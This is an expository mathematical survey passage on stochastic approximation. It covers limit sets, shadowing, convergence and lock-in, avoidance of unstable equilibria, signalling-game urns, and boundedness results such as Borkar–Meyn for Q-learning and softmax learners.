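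A finite sum of squares stops S(n) from growing but may not be enough for convergence. Near a resting place, a point at distance d moves at a speed of about d², so it needs about 1/d units of time to leave. In that time, noise with step size a adds up to roughly √(a/d). This is comparable to d when d is about a^(1/3), and crossing the resting place then takes about a^(−1/3) units of time. The expected number of crossings over the whole run is therefore roughly proportional to the sum of a(n)^(4/3), which is infinite for steps n^(−α) with α ≤ 3/4. This scaling estimate is not a proof, but it suggests that a process with steps n^(−0.7), which satisfy Borkar's conditions, would also circle forever. With steps of 1/n the sum is finite, and the process should settle.

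In a second example of Benaïm's, the limit set depends on whether the squared step sizes have a finite sum. Under the ODE, points rotate at a constant speed, and every circle with radius between 1 and 2 is a periodic orbit. From any other nonzero radius, the flow leads to the ring formed by these circles. The learning process takes steps of size n^(−α), and noise acts on its radius. If α is above 1/2, the sum is finite, the accumulated noise converges, and the process settles on a single circle whose radius is random. If α is 1/2 or less, the radius wanders over the whole range from 1 to 2 forever, and the limit set is the full ring, which is not the limit set of any solution of the ODE.

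### When a single solution follows the whole run

A solution shadows the process if the distance between them tends to zero. The two then have the same limit set, so if every solution converges, a shadowed process does too. A shadowing solution exists if the tracking errors shrink faster than the flow contracts. With step sizes A/n, these errors decay at rate 1/(2A) in clock time.

Contraction shrinks errors forward in time, but it can make it harder to find one starting point whose ODE solution tracks the process for the whole run. Running the ODE backwards from the path's position at time t to time zero gives a candidate starting point. If the process followed the ODE exactly, every t would give the same candidate. In fact, each new window introduces an error of about e^(−t/(2A)), and where the flow contracts at rate c, running it backwards multiplies this error by e^(ct). The candidates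 therefore shift by about e^((c − 1/(2A))t) from one window to the next. If 1/(2A) is greater than c, these shifts have a finite sum, so the candidates converge, and the solution starting from their limit shadows the process.

The shadowing theorem of Benaïm and Hirsch makes this precise, with c as the fastest rate at which the flow contracts in any direction. If every solution tends to one of finitely many equilibria both forwards and backwards in time (with solutions from far away flowing inwards), c depends only on the eigenvalues of the derivative matrices of h at the equilibria. It is the absolute value of their most negative real part, or zero if no real part is negative.

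In the planar example, the eigenvalues are 0 and −2 at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and both are 1 at the origin. So c = 2, and the condition 1/(2A) > 2 becomes A < 1/4. Benaïm uses this to show that the process converges to an equilibrium with probability one when bounded noise acts on both coordinates. A theorem of Pemantle's rules out the origin as the limit.

Such small steps make progress very slow. With A = 0.2, the clock advances by only 2.9 units in a million updates, and a solution that starts on the unit circle at 90° is then still about 19° short of the equilibrium it approaches. The condition also seems stricter than this example needs, because the rate of 2 comes from contraction towards the circle, while the risk of circling for ever comes from motion along it. If the angle follows dθ/dt = sin²θ on its own, the derivative of sin²θ is zero at both equilibria, and the theorem gives convergence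 for every A.

Steps of size n^(−α) with α < 1 never satisfy the condition. Steps of size 1/(n ln n) always satisfy it, but a billion updates advance the clock by less than 4 units.

### Conditions that leave only equilibria

If the ODE's only internally chain transitive sets are single equilibria, the limit set theorem gives convergence for every step size it covers, so there is no need to compare rates.

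A strict Lyapunov function is a continuous function V that decreases along every solution except at equilibria. If one exists and the equilibria are countable, the process converges to one of them. Suppose v is a value that V does not take at any equilibrium. Within a compact region, every solution that starts at or below v is below it by at least some margin δ after time T. A chain that has reached v or below therefore cannot get back above v if each jump raises V by less than δ. Because the equilibria are countable, there is such a v between any two values of V, so V must be constant on an internally chain transitive set. The set then consists only of equilibria, and because it is connected and countable, it is a single point.

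For stochastic gradient descent, the expected loss is a strict Lyapunov function. In a potential game whose players follow their payoff gradients without reaching the edges of their strategy sets, the negative of the common potential is a strict Lyapunov function. If h depends on a single variable on a line, as it does for urns with two colours, the negative of the integral of h is one too. The one-way circle has no strict Lyapunov function V, because V would have to decrease all the way around and still return to its starting value.

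The conclusion is weaker when there are uncountably many equilibria, as on the floor of a flat valley in a loss function. Pemantle explains that the limit set still consists of equilibria with one common value of V, provided the values of V at equilibria contain no interval. But the process may keep drifting along the valley floor.

A second criterion requires no Lyapunov function. Suppose there are finitely many equilibria and every bounded solution tends to one of them both forwards and backwards in time. A solution that leaves one equilibrium and arrives at another is a connecting orbit. Benaïm shows that the process converges to an equilibrium if the connecting orbits form no cycle. Without cycles, an internally chain transitive set contains an equilibrium with no connecting orbit leading out of it. That equilibrium is an attractor for the flow on the set, so it must be the whole set.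 The one-way circle does not meet this criterion, because one half leads from 0° to 180° and the other leads back.

Benaïm, Berah and Germain (2026), in *Selection principles for quasi-stationary distributions and reinforcement processes*, analyse a process whose possible limits are again single equilibria. A walker moves at random among finitely many states and may die at any step. After each death it restarts at a state drawn from a weighted record of the states it has visited. The equilibria of the ODE are the quasi-stationary distributions, which stay the same from one step to the next among walkers that survive. Under their assumptions there are finitely many, each with a different survival probability per step. Orbits connecting them lead only towards higher survival probabilities, so they cannot form a cycle, and the record converges with probability one.

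The ODE does not determine which equilibrium the record reaches, because the step sizes also matter. Benaïm and colleagues show that with steps of 1/(n+1), the record always reaches the equilibrium with the highest survival probability. If the steps instead shrink like n^(−α) for α < 1, the record reaches each equilibrium with positive probability.

### Two variables and shrinking area

By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, if the equilibria are isolated, a bounded solution in the plane approaches an equilibrium, a periodic orbit, or a loop of equilibria and connecting orbits. Benaïm and Hirsch prove a similar result for noisy processes in the plane, where each point of the limit set is an equilibrium, lies on a periodic orbit, or belongs to a cycle of connecting orbits. The main difference is that the limit set of a noisy process can be a whole ring of periodic orbits, which is impossible for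 a single solution.

In higher dimensions, solutions can be chaotic, and there is no comparable list. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* presents Conley's theorem as the nearest substitute. The theorem shows that every system converges to sets on which it cycles, up to small errors.

A planar flow that shrinks areas also has no periodic orbits or cycles of connecting orbits. Either would enclose a region that the flow maps onto itself, so the region's area would stay constant. Benaïm and Hirsch show that if the flow shrinks every area and has countably many equilibria, the process converges to one of them. The flow shrinks areas wherever the divergence of h is negative. The divergence is the derivative of h's first component with respect to the first variable plus that of its second component with respect to the second.

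*Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) applies the limit set theorem to a two-dimensional economic model. The chain recurrent points in this model are exactly the steady states, so the process can settle only among them.

### Stochastic fictitious play with two actions

In fictitious play, each player records how often the opponent has chosen each action and plays a best response to those frequencies. The best response changes abruptly where a player is indifferent between actions, which makes the averaged update discontinuous. Stochastic fictitious play smooths the update by adding small random shocks to the payoffs, so that the probability of choosing an action varies continuously with the recorded frequencies.

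Consider a game with two players and two actions each. Let x₁ and x₂ be the fractions of past rounds in which players 1 and 2 chose their first action. Player 1 now chooses it with probability β₁(x₂), and player 2 with probability β₂(x₁). The records are running averages, so their step size is 1/(n+1) and the mean ODE is

dx₁/dt = β₁(x₂) − x₁, dx₂/dt = β₂(x₁) − x₂.

The records and the noise are bounded, so all the assumptions of the limit set theorem hold if β₁ and β₂ are Lipschitz. Benaïm and Hirsch point this out for a broad class of rules based on averages of past observations. Since β₁ does not depend on x₁ and β₂ does not depend on x₂, each equation contributes −1 to the divergence. The divergence is therefore −2 at every point, whatever the payoffs, and the flow multiplies every area by e^(−2t) over time t. It follows that the records converge in every such game with countably many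 equilibria.

The logit rule always satisfies this last requirement. Under this rule, a player whose first action has an expected advantage of D chooses it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D/τ)), where τ > 0 sets the amount of randomness. At an equilibrium, x₁ = β₁(β₂(x₁)). The difference between the two sides is an analytic function of x₁ with opposite signs at 0 and 1, so it has only finitely many zeros between them.

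In matching pennies, the expected advantages from showing heads are again 4x₂ − 2 and 2 − 4x₁. The only equilibrium is x₁ = x₂ = 1/2, where the eigenvalues are −1 ± i/τ. The records spiral inwards, unlike the strategies of players who follow their payoff gradients. The distance to the equilibrium shrinks like e^(−t) for every τ, but the spiral turns faster when τ is smaller. With τ = 0.1, one lap near the equilibrium takes 0.63 units of clock time. In that time, the total number of rounds grows by a factor of about 1.9, and the ODE solution's distance from the equilibrium falls by the same factor.

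A learning process that converges can still have several possible limits. Suppose that both players receive 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. The expected advantage of the first action is then 2x₂ − 1 for player 1 and 2x₁ − 1 for player 2. With τ = 0.25, the ODE has three equilibria, at which both players choose their first action about 2%, 50% or 98% of the time. The area argument guarantees convergence to one of the three but does not rule out the middle one, which is unstable. The random shocks make the outer two differ slightly from the Nash equilibria in which the players always match.

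The argument works only with two variables. When each player has three actions, the two players' records have four free variables. The ODE still shrinks four-dimensional volume, now by a factor of e^(−4t), but a closed loop has zero volume, so the shrinking does not rule out cycles, which do occur in some larger games.

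## Which outcomes have positive probability

In the matching game at the end of the last section, stochastic fictitious play converges to one of three equilibria, but the limit set theorem does not determine which. Two results that use more information about the noise show that the process converges to each outer equilibrium with positive probability and to the middle one with probability zero.

### Attainable points

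A point p is attainable if, for every time t and every neighbourhood of p, the process has a positive probability of entering that neighbourhood after time t. The basin of an attractor A is the set of points from which solutions of the ODE flow to A. Benaïm proves in his 1999 lecture notes that if the basin of A contains an attainable point, then the limit set lies in A with positive probability. The proof gives a lower bound:

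P(limit set lies in A) ≥ P(X enters U after time t) × (1 − w(t)).

Here U is a small open set around the attainable point, well inside the basin. The term w(t) bounds the probability that, in any window after time t, the path strays from the ODE solution by more than a fixed distance. The first factor is positive because the point is attainable. The second is positive for large t because w(t) tends to zero under the assumptions of the tracking theorem.

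In stochastic fictitious play with the logit rule, every action always has positive probability, so the records can by chance come close to any point. Both outer equilibria therefore have positive probability from every starting point, though that probability can be extremely small. For example, if a player has chosen the first action in half of 1,000 rounds, raising the fraction to 90% takes 4,000 further choices of that action in a row.

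A run can have probability zero of converging to some attractors. For example, h(x) = x − x³ has attractors at −1 and 1. If the noise is +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, every step from a point between 0.11 and 0.94 goes up, because h(x) exceeds 0.1 there. A run that starts at 0.8 with small steps can therefore never become negative, so it converges to −1 with probability zero.

### Lock-in

Borkar uses the term lock-in probability for the chance that a process converges to an attractor, given that it is in the attractor's basin at step n. The urn in which the majority colour of three drawn balls decides the next ball allows an explicit estimate. Suppose the urn holds n balls, of which 60% are red. While the fraction of red balls is above 1/2, the averaged update pushes it up, so only noise can bring it down. If the accumulated noise never reaches −0.1, the fraction stays above 1/2 and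 tends to 1. Each draw has variance at most 1/4, and the squares of the remaining step sizes add up to less than 1/n. By Doob's inequality,

P(accumulated noise ever reaches −0.1) ≤ (1/4n) / 0.1² = 25/n.

With 1,000 balls, the chance that red permanently loses its lead is at most 2.5%. Because the noise in each draw is bounded, Hoeffding's inequality gives a smaller bound of e^(−0.02n) for an urn with n balls, which is about two in a billion when n is 1,000.

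The general proof, which Kamal (2010), in *On the convergence, lock-in probability and sample complexity of stochastic approximation*, sets out, cuts the rest of the run into windows of fixed clock time. Let B be a suitable bounded open set that contains the attractor and lies inside its basin. If the path starts a window in B and stays close enough to the ODE solution, it also starts the next window in B. Failure therefore requires the noise to exceed a fixed level in some window. Adding up these probabilities gives Borkar's bound,

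P(convergence to A | x(n) in B) ≥ 1 − C × ( a(n)² + a(n+1)² + … ),

for n large enough and some constant C. The bound needs Borkar's conditions for the tracking theorem except boundedness, and step sizes that never grow by more than a constant factor. With steps of size n^(−0.6), the bound on the failure probability shrinks only like n^(−0.2), so reducing it tenfold takes 100,000 times as many updates.

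Stronger conditions on the noise give much faster rates. The table compares them for steps of size 1/n.

| Result | Noise | Attractor | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borkar | Conditional mean square at most K(1 + \|x(n)\|²) | Any | Order 1/n |
| Kamal | \|M(n+1)\|/(1 + \|x(n)\|) has exponentially small tails | Any | Order exp(−c n^(1/4)) |
| Thoppe and Borkar | Exponentially small tails | Equilibrium whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts | Order √n exp(−c√n) |

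The last result comes from *A Concentration Bound for Stochastic Approximation via Alekseev’s Formula* and also requires a smoother h. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation with iterate-dependent Markov noise* (2016) derives a lock-in bound for noise that depends on a changing environment, and *Analysis of stochastic approximation schemes with set-valued maps* (2017) derives one for averaged updates that can take a set of values.

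All these bounds assume that the process is already in the basin, which Thoppe and Borkar regard as the key limitation of their own result. The probability of reaching the basin from a given start has to be found separately. A designer could project the process back into the basin whenever it leaves, or start it there with very small steps, but both require knowing in advance where the desired equilibrium is. With a fixed step size, the sum of the squared step sizes is infinite, so Borkar's bound gives no guarantee and rare escapes remain possible.

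### Why unstable equilibria are avoided

An equilibrium is linearly unstable if the matrix of derivatives of h there has an eigenvalue with positive real part. The simplest example is h(x) = x, with its equilibrium at zero. With step sizes 1/n, the recursion is x(n+1) = (1 + 1/n)x(n) + M(n+1)/n. Dividing by n + 1 and adding up gives

x(n)/n = x(1) + M(2)/(1·2) + M(3)/(2·3) + … + M(n)/((n−1)n).

If the noise has bounded variance, the right-hand side converges to a random number W. Unless W is zero, |x(n)| grows in proportion to n. If the noise terms are independent normal variables, W is normal, so W equals zero with probability zero. Without noise, a process that starts at zero stays at zero.

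Pemantle gives a one-dimensional argument that does not require h to be linear. With step sizes 1/n, the total noise after step n is of order 1/√n, so it has a fixed positive chance of pushing the process a distance of that order away from the equilibrium. From there h pushes the process further out, and the remaining noise is too weak to bring it back with certainty. So at every step, the conditional probability of converging to the equilibrium, given the past, is below a fixed number smaller than 1. But if the process converges there, this conditional probability must tend to 1 along the run, so convergence has probability zero.

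Pemantle extended the result to several dimensions in 1990, for noise that pushes in every direction. Brandière and Duflo published a version in 1996 that needs noise only in the unstable directions, and many papers have relied on it. Raimond and Tarrès (2023), in *Non-convergence to unstable equilibriums for continuous-time and discrete-time stochastic processes*, found several errors in the 1996 proof and proved a corrected theorem, which also implies Pemantle's. Their theorem assumes that the squared step sizes have a finite sum, that the conditional mean square of the noise in the unstable directions stays above some positive constant, and that the whole noise has a bounded conditional moment of some order above 2. Brandière and Duflo assumed only a bounded second moment, and the corrected theorem does not recover their original statement.

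The theorem also requires the averaged update h to be smooth. At a saddle, which has both stable and unstable directions, the points whose solutions flow into the equilibrium form a curved surface. The process escapes if noise pushes it off this surface, but because the surface bends, noise along the stable directions also changes the distance to it, which introduces an error. Suppose the derivative of h changes by at most a constant times |x − y|^ν between nearby points x and y, with 0 < ν ≤ 1. With bounded noise and step sizes n^(−γ), the errors after step n add up to order n^(1−γ(1+ν)), while the noise that pushes the process off the surface is of order n^(1/2−γ). The errors are negligible if γν > 1/2, which requires ν > 1/2 for step sizes 1/n and ν > 0.83 for step sizes n^(−0.6). If h is twice continuously differentiable, then ν = 1 and the condition holds for every γ above 1/2. If every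 direction is unstable, there is no such surface, and h only needs to be continuously differentiable.

The middle equilibrium of the matching game meets all these conditions. With τ = 0.25, its eigenvalues are 1 and −3, and both players' fractions rise or fall together in the unstable direction. The logit rule is smooth, and noise persists in the unstable direction because each player's choice near this point is close to an independent coin flip. The process therefore converges to one of the outer equilibria with probability one.

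Benaïm observes in *On strict convergence of stochastic gradients* (2016) that the proofs of theorems on non-convergence to an unstable point also show that the point repels the process. *Stochastic optimization with momentum* (2020) extends avoidance of unstable points to ODEs whose right-hand side changes over time, as it does for some momentum methods. The theorem does not cover the centre of matching pennies when players follow their payoff gradients, since the eigenvalues there, ±4i, have zero real part.

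### When noise vanishes at pure strategies

A player who samples actions from a mixed strategy generates less noise as the strategy approaches a single action. At a pure strategy there is no noise, so the avoidance theorem does not apply, and its conclusion can be false.

Suppose a learner chooses action 1 with probability x and otherwise chooses action 2. Action 1 always has payoff 1, and action 2 always has payoff 1/2. After each choice, the learner increases the probability p of the chosen action by (step size) × (payoff) × (1 − p). The mean ODE is dx/dt = x(1 − x)/2. Its equilibrium at x = 0, where the learner always takes the worse action, is linearly unstable with eigenvalue 1/2.

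Let x start at 1/2, with step sizes 4/5, 4/6, 4/7 and so on. As long as the learner keeps choosing action 2, x takes the values

6/(3·4), 6/(4·5), 6/(5·6), …

The probability of never choosing action 1 is the product of 1 − 6/(k(k+1)) over k = 3, 4, 5, … Each factor equals (k−2)(k+3)/(k(k+1)), so most terms cancel, and the product is exactly 1/10. The learner therefore has at least a 10% chance of converging to an unstable equilibrium, even though the step sizes satisfy the usual conditions. This can happen because the probability of trying action 1 falls so fast that its sum over all rounds is finite. Stochastic fictitious play avoids this problem because the logit rule keeps the probability of every action above a positive minimum.

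Signalling games, which model how a shared language can emerge, have the same difficulty. A sender observes one of several equally likely states and chooses a signal. A receiver sees the signal and chooses an act, and both are rewarded if the act matches the state. In the urn version, the sender has an urn for each state, with one colour of ball per signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, with one colour per act. Each player chooses by drawing a ball, and after a success adds another of the same colour to the urn. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) uses the same kind of reinforcement.

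Argiento, Pemantle, Skyrms and Volkov proved in 2009 that in a game with two states, two signals and two acts, the players reach a perfect signalling system with probability one. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès studied larger games in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2018), tracking each state-signal pair's share of all past successes. As a pair's share approaches zero, so does the noise in it. The averaged update also contains ratios that are undefined where a state or signal accounts for none of the successes.

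Hu and colleagues therefore work with the random process directly. They show that the expected payoff, given the current urns, increases on average from each round to the next. Because this payoff is bounded, it converges, and they use this to prove that the shares approach the equilibria of the mean ODE. They also show which sets of pairings can survive. Each set can be drawn as a pattern of lines joining each state to the signals with which it keeps succeeding. Any pattern has positive probability if every state and signal has a line and each connected group contains only one state or only one signal.

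In one such pattern with three states and three signals, the sender uses two signals for the first state and the third signal for both other states. After the third signal, the receiver can only guess which of those two states occurred, so the long-run success rate is 2/3 instead of 1. Communication can therefore remain imperfect forever with positive probability.

A pairing of a state and a signal that has fallen behind rarely recovers. Suppose it has v past successes, while its state and its signal each have at least ck successes in total after k rounds. With three states, the chance that the next round adds a success to this pairing is at most (1/3)(v/(ck))². Summing this over all rounds after round n bounds the chance of another success by about v²/(3c²n). For v = 5 and c = 0.1, the bound is about 8% after 10,000 rounds and 0.8% after 100,000.

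### Where a process spends its time

If a process does not converge, its occupation measure shows how often it visits each part of its limit set, which the limit set alone does not show. For any region, the occupation measure gives the fraction of time up to t that the path has spent there. If the path stays bounded, then with probability one every limit of the clock-time occupation measures is an invariant measure of the flow, meaning a probability distribution that the flow leaves unchanged. Benaïm and Sebastian Schreiber proved a general result of this kind.

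On the one-way circle from the last section, noise can keep a process moving forever. But every invariant measure is concentrated on the two resting points, so the fraction of clock time spent near them tends to one. In matching pennies with payoff gradients, the invariant measures away from the edges are spread evenly around each circle. So if the path stays clear of the edges, the clock-time averages of p and q tend to the Nash equilibrium, even if the strategies keep circling.

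Averages over rounds may not converge. With step sizes 1/n, the total number of rounds grows by a factor of about 4.8 in each lap, so the latest lap always accounts for most of the average. If p follows a circle of radius r, its average over rounds keeps oscillating around 1/2 with an amplitude of about r/√17, or about a quarter of the radius.

In *Occupation Measures in the ODE Method*, Katselis (2026) derived convergence rates for both kinds of average when the ODE has one equilibrium and every solution approaches it exponentially fast. The error is the root-mean-square distance from the equilibrium along the run. For step sizes proportional to n^(−α) with 1/2 < α < 1, the expected error is at most of order n^(−(1−α)/2) when updates count by clock time, and n^(−α/2) when they count equally. At α = 0.75, a million times as many updates reduces the first bound by a factor of 5.6 and the second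 by a factor of 178. With steps of 1/n and a large enough constant in front, the bounds are of order 1/√(ln n) and √(ln n / n). Clock time gives more weight to early updates, when the process is still far from the equilibrium, so its average improves more slowly. These rates do not extend to processes that keep cycling. For those, the general theorem identifies the possible limits of the occupation measures but gives no speed of convergence.

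## Bounded updates and correlated noise

The tracking theorem assumes that the parameters stay bounded, but estimated values and network weights can grow without bound. It also assumes that the noise has zero mean given the past, which fails when the data are correlated over time, as when the environment's current state affects its next one.

### The Borkar–Meyn theorem

Borkar and Meyn (2000), in *The O.D.E. Method for Convergence of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning*, describe boundedness as a bottleneck in many applications of the ODE method. They prove it by examining the averaged update from far away, an idea they took from the study of queueing networks. For a scale c ≥ 1, let

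h_c(x) = h(cx)/c.

If the parameters are at distance c from the origin, dividing them by c gives a path that starts at distance 1 and follows h_c instead of h. The theorem has four conditions:

- h is Lipschitz, and h_c(x) tends to a limit h_∞(x) for every x as c grows.
- The origin is an asymptotically stable equilibrium of dx/dt = h_∞(x), so solutions that start near it stay near it and tend to it.
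- M is martingale difference noise with conditional mean square at most K(1 + |x(n)|²).
- The step sizes lie between 0 and 1, with an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares.

Then x(n) stays bounded with probability one from any starting point. If the original ODE also has a single equilibrium that is stable and attracts every solution, x(n) converges to it.

The second condition concerns only the limiting equation. For example, h(x) = 2 tanh(x) − x has three equilibria, but h(cx)/c tends to −x as c grows, so the process stays bounded and the limit set theorem applies. The recursion for h(x) = −x³ can diverge, and this update fails the first condition because h(cx)/c = −c²x³ has no limit.

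The proof divides the run into windows of about T units of clock time. Within each window, it divides the parameters by their size r at the start of the window, if r is above 1. The noise condition limits the rescaled noise enough that the rescaled path stays close to a solution of dx/dt = h_r(x). For large r, this solution is close to a solution of the limiting equation, and solutions of the limiting equation shrink to a small fraction of their starting size if T is long enough. Late in the run, parameters that start a window with size above some R therefore end it at no more than half that size. They can grow only by a bounded factor within a window, so they cannot escape to infinity.

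### Linear updates and Lyapunov tests

For h(x) = b − Ax, with a matrix A and a vector b, rescaling gives

h_c(x) = b/c − Ax → −Ax.

The constant b drops out, and the origin attracts all solutions exactly when every eigenvalue of A has positive real part. For example, if h(x) = 1,000 − x and the process is at one million, the rescaled equation is dx/dt = 0.001 − x, starting from 1. Its solution falls to 0.136 after two units of clock time. The constant 1,000 determines where the process settles but has almost no effect this far from that point.

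An older approach uses a Lyapunov function directly. Vidyasagar restates a theorem of Gladyshev in which this function is the squared distance to the target x*. The theorem requires h to point inwards, so that (x − x*)·h(x) is negative and bounded away from zero on every ring around x*. It also requires |h(x)| to be at most a constant times |x − x*|. Under these conditions, the process is bounded if the squared step sizes have a finite sum. The function h need not be continuous away from x*.

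Neither test covers every case. Suppose h(x, y) = (−x − 10y, −y). Both eigenvalues of A are 1, so the Borkar–Meyn theorem applies, but at (1, −1) the solution moves away from the origin before it returns, which violates Gladyshev's condition. In matching pennies with payoff gradients, imagine that the two parameters could leave the interval from 0 to 1. The limiting ODE then rotates around the origin without approaching it, so the Borkar–Meyn condition fails. Gladyshev's condition fails too, because h is perpendicular to the line from the centre. Yet the squared distance r² from the centre satisfies

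expected next r² ≤ (1 + Ca(n)²) r² + Ca(n)²

for some constant C. By the Robbins–Siegmund theorem, which *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) generalises, a non-negative quantity with this property converges to a finite value if the squared step sizes have a finite sum. So the parameters stay bounded even though they need not converge.

### Q-learning by a single agent

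In Q-learning, an agent in state s takes action u, receives a reward r(s, u) and moves to a random next state s′. The table entry Q(s, u) estimates the total reward from then on, with a reward k steps ahead weighted by γ^k for a discount factor γ below 1. The update is

Q(s, u) ← Q(s, u) + a(n) × ( r(s, u) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, u) ).

If every entry of Q changes at every step, the averaged update is F(Q) − Q, where F(Q)(s, u) is r(s, u) plus γ times the expected value of max Q(s′, ·). Rescaling divides the rewards by c and leaves the other terms unchanged, because the maximum of cQ is c times the maximum of Q. As c grows, the rescaled update tends to F_∞(Q) − Q, where F_∞ is F without the rewards.

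If every entry of Q changes by at most d, its maximum changes by at most d. Applying F_∞ to any two tables therefore multiplies the largest difference between them by at most γ, which makes F_∞ a contraction. The largest absolute entry of a limiting solution then falls at least as fast as e^(−(1−γ)t), so the theorem gives boundedness. With γ = 0.99, however, this exponential bound takes 100 units of clock time to fall by a factor of about 2.7.

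For a discounted table, boundedness also has an elementary proof, which *A Smooth Polynomial Lyapunov Certificate for Convergence of Q-Learning* (2024) gives for several versions of the rule. Let R be the largest absolute reward and B the larger of R/(1 − γ) and the largest absolute initial entry. If the step size is at most 1 and all current entries are at most B in size, each new entry is a weighted average of the old one and a target of size at most R + γB ≤ B. No entry can therefore exceed B in size.

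Without discounting, R/(1 − γ) is infinite and this argument fails. Borkar and Meyn used their theorem to prove for the first time that Q-learning converges when it minimises average cost and updates different entries at different times. For two-player games that continue without discounting until they reach a final state, boundedness needs a long separate proof, which *Stochastic Shortest Path Games and Q-Learning* (2014) gives by comparing the game with a single-player problem.

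### Learners who choose by softmax

Now let several players repeat a game that has no states. Each player keeps a value Q(u) for each action and chooses by the logit rule, also called softmax, so the probability π(u) of action u is proportional to exp(Q(u)/τ). The parameter τ is called the temperature. After a payoff r, the player moves the value of the chosen action by a(n)(r − Q(u)). The averaged update is

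π(u) × ( r̄(u) − Q(u) ),

where r̄(u) is the expected payoff of u against the other players' current strategies.

Multiplying all values by c affects choices in the same way as dividing the temperature by c. With values of 1 and 0.9 and τ = 0.1, the player chooses the better action 73% of the time. With c = 10, this rises to 99.995%. As c grows, the softmax approaches a hard maximum, and the limiting update is −Q(u) for the action with the highest value and zero for the others. This limit is discontinuous where two actions tie. If h were Lipschitz, every h_c would have the same Lipschitz constant and the limit would be continuous, so h is not Lipschitz. Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, identifies this obstacle for a single agent that explores by softmax.

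The origin also does not attract all solutions. If a player's two values are 0 and −1, then under the limiting rule the player always chooses the first action, whose value is already 0, and never updates the second. The same happens for any negative second value, so there are resting points arbitrarily close to the origin. *A Generalization of the Borkar-Meyn Theorem for Stochastic Recursive Inclusions* (2015) extends the theorem to updates that can take a set of values, which allows for the jump, but these resting points remain.

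The values stay bounded all the same. After each round, the chosen action has value

(1 − a(n)) Q(u) + a(n) r,

which is a weighted average of the old value and the payoff if the step size is at most 1. If payoffs and initial values lie between −1 and 1, so do all later values, however the opponents behave. *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players* (2024) uses the same kind of weighted average for every player in a network, and the bound does not depend on the number of players.

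Bounded values also keep the probability of every action above a positive minimum. For two players with m actions each and payoffs between −1 and 1, *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024) derives a minimum of 1/((m − 1)e^(2/τ) + 1). With two actions, this is 12% at τ = 1 but only two in a billion at τ = 0.1. On the bounded region, h is Lipschitz, so the tracking theorem applies even though the Borkar–Meyn theorem does not.

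Some rules divide the step size by the probability of the chosen action, so that the values of rarely chosen actions adjust as fast as the others. The averaged update is then r̄(u) − Q(u), whose limit −Q(u) meets the stability condition. But the actual step can exceed 1, and the noise can grow exponentially with the values. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) avoids both problems by exploring at random, which gives each of the m actions a probability of at least ε/m. With ε = 0.1, two actions and step sizes 1/n, the actual step is at most 20/n, so it stays below 1 after 20 rounds.

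### Weights in place of a table

The weighted-average argument fails when Q(s, u) is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, because each update then changes the estimates for many states at once. Baird showed in 1995 that the weights can diverge in an example with seven states and no rewards. Meyn simulated a variant with one non-zero cost, in which the agent explored half the time and otherwise took the action with the best estimated value. The weights converged with γ = 0.95 and diverged with γ = 0.99.

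Meyn's remedy is a softmax whose temperature rises in proportion to the size of the weights once that size exceeds 1. Doubling large weights then leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so rescaling no longer produces a hard maximum. The weights stay bounded if the softmax is close enough to greedy and the probability ε of random exploration is below

(1 − γ)² / ((1 − γ)² + γ²).

For γ = 0.99, Meyn's limit on ε is about one in 10,000. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, bounded the expected squared size of the weights for the same kind of rule. They also ran the rule on Baird's example with γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, and the weights remained bounded in ten runs of 1,500 steps. Meyn's limit therefore seems stricter than necessary for this example.

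Bounded weights need not converge to a unique answer. In *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, Mehta and Meyn (2026) constructed a problem in which the features can represent the correct values exactly, yet the equation that the algorithm solves has two solutions. In ten simulated runs from the same starting point, nine approached one solution and the tenth approached the other.

### Noise with memory

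Data from a changing environment usually form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The recursion becomes

x(n+1) = x(n) + a(n) H(x(n), Y(n+1)),

where Y is the chain and H is the update for given data. Suppose that payoffs are +1 in a good state and −1 in a bad one, and that the state stays the same with probability 0.9. The long-run average is 0. But after a good state the expected next payoff is 0.8, so the noise does not have zero mean given the past.

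The standard way to handle this is to add up all the expected payoffs from now on. From the good state they are 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, and from the bad state −5. Call this total v(y). It solves the Poisson equation

v(y) − E[ v(next state) | y ] = payoff in y − long-run average,

which in the good state reads 5 − 4 = 1. Each payoff therefore splits into two parts:

payoff at n = ( v(Y(n+1)) − E[ v(Y(n+1)) | Y(n) ] ) + ( v(Y(n)) − v(Y(n+1)) ).

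The first part is martingale difference noise, so it still averages out, although memory raises its variance to 9, from 1 for independent payoffs of +1 or −1. In the second part, neighbouring terms nearly cancel. With decreasing step sizes, their weighted sum over a window is at most ten times the window's first step size, so it vanishes as the steps shrink. Benaïm's condition on the accumulated noise in each window therefore still holds.

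If the learner's actions affect the environment, the chain's transitions depend on x. Each fixed x then has its own long-run distribution and its own function v, and the averaged update h(x) is the mean of H(x, ·) over that distribution. Because v changes as x moves, there is a third term. If v is Lipschitz in x, each step changes v by order a(n), and the total effect over a window again vanishes. *Dynamics of stochastic approximation with iterate-dependent Markov noise* assumes that the Poisson equation has a solution and that each x has a unique long-run distribution. *Stochastic Approximation in a Markovian Framework Revisited* (2019) derives conditions under which both v and the average are Lipschitz.

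Borkar's alternative uses occupation measures, which record how often the chain visits each state during a window. As the step sizes shrink, x hardly moves while the chain passes through many states, so the occupation measure approaches a long-run distribution of the chain for fixed x. This gives the same ODE if the chain has only one such distribution. If it has several, the velocity at x can take several values, and the ODE becomes a differential inclusion.

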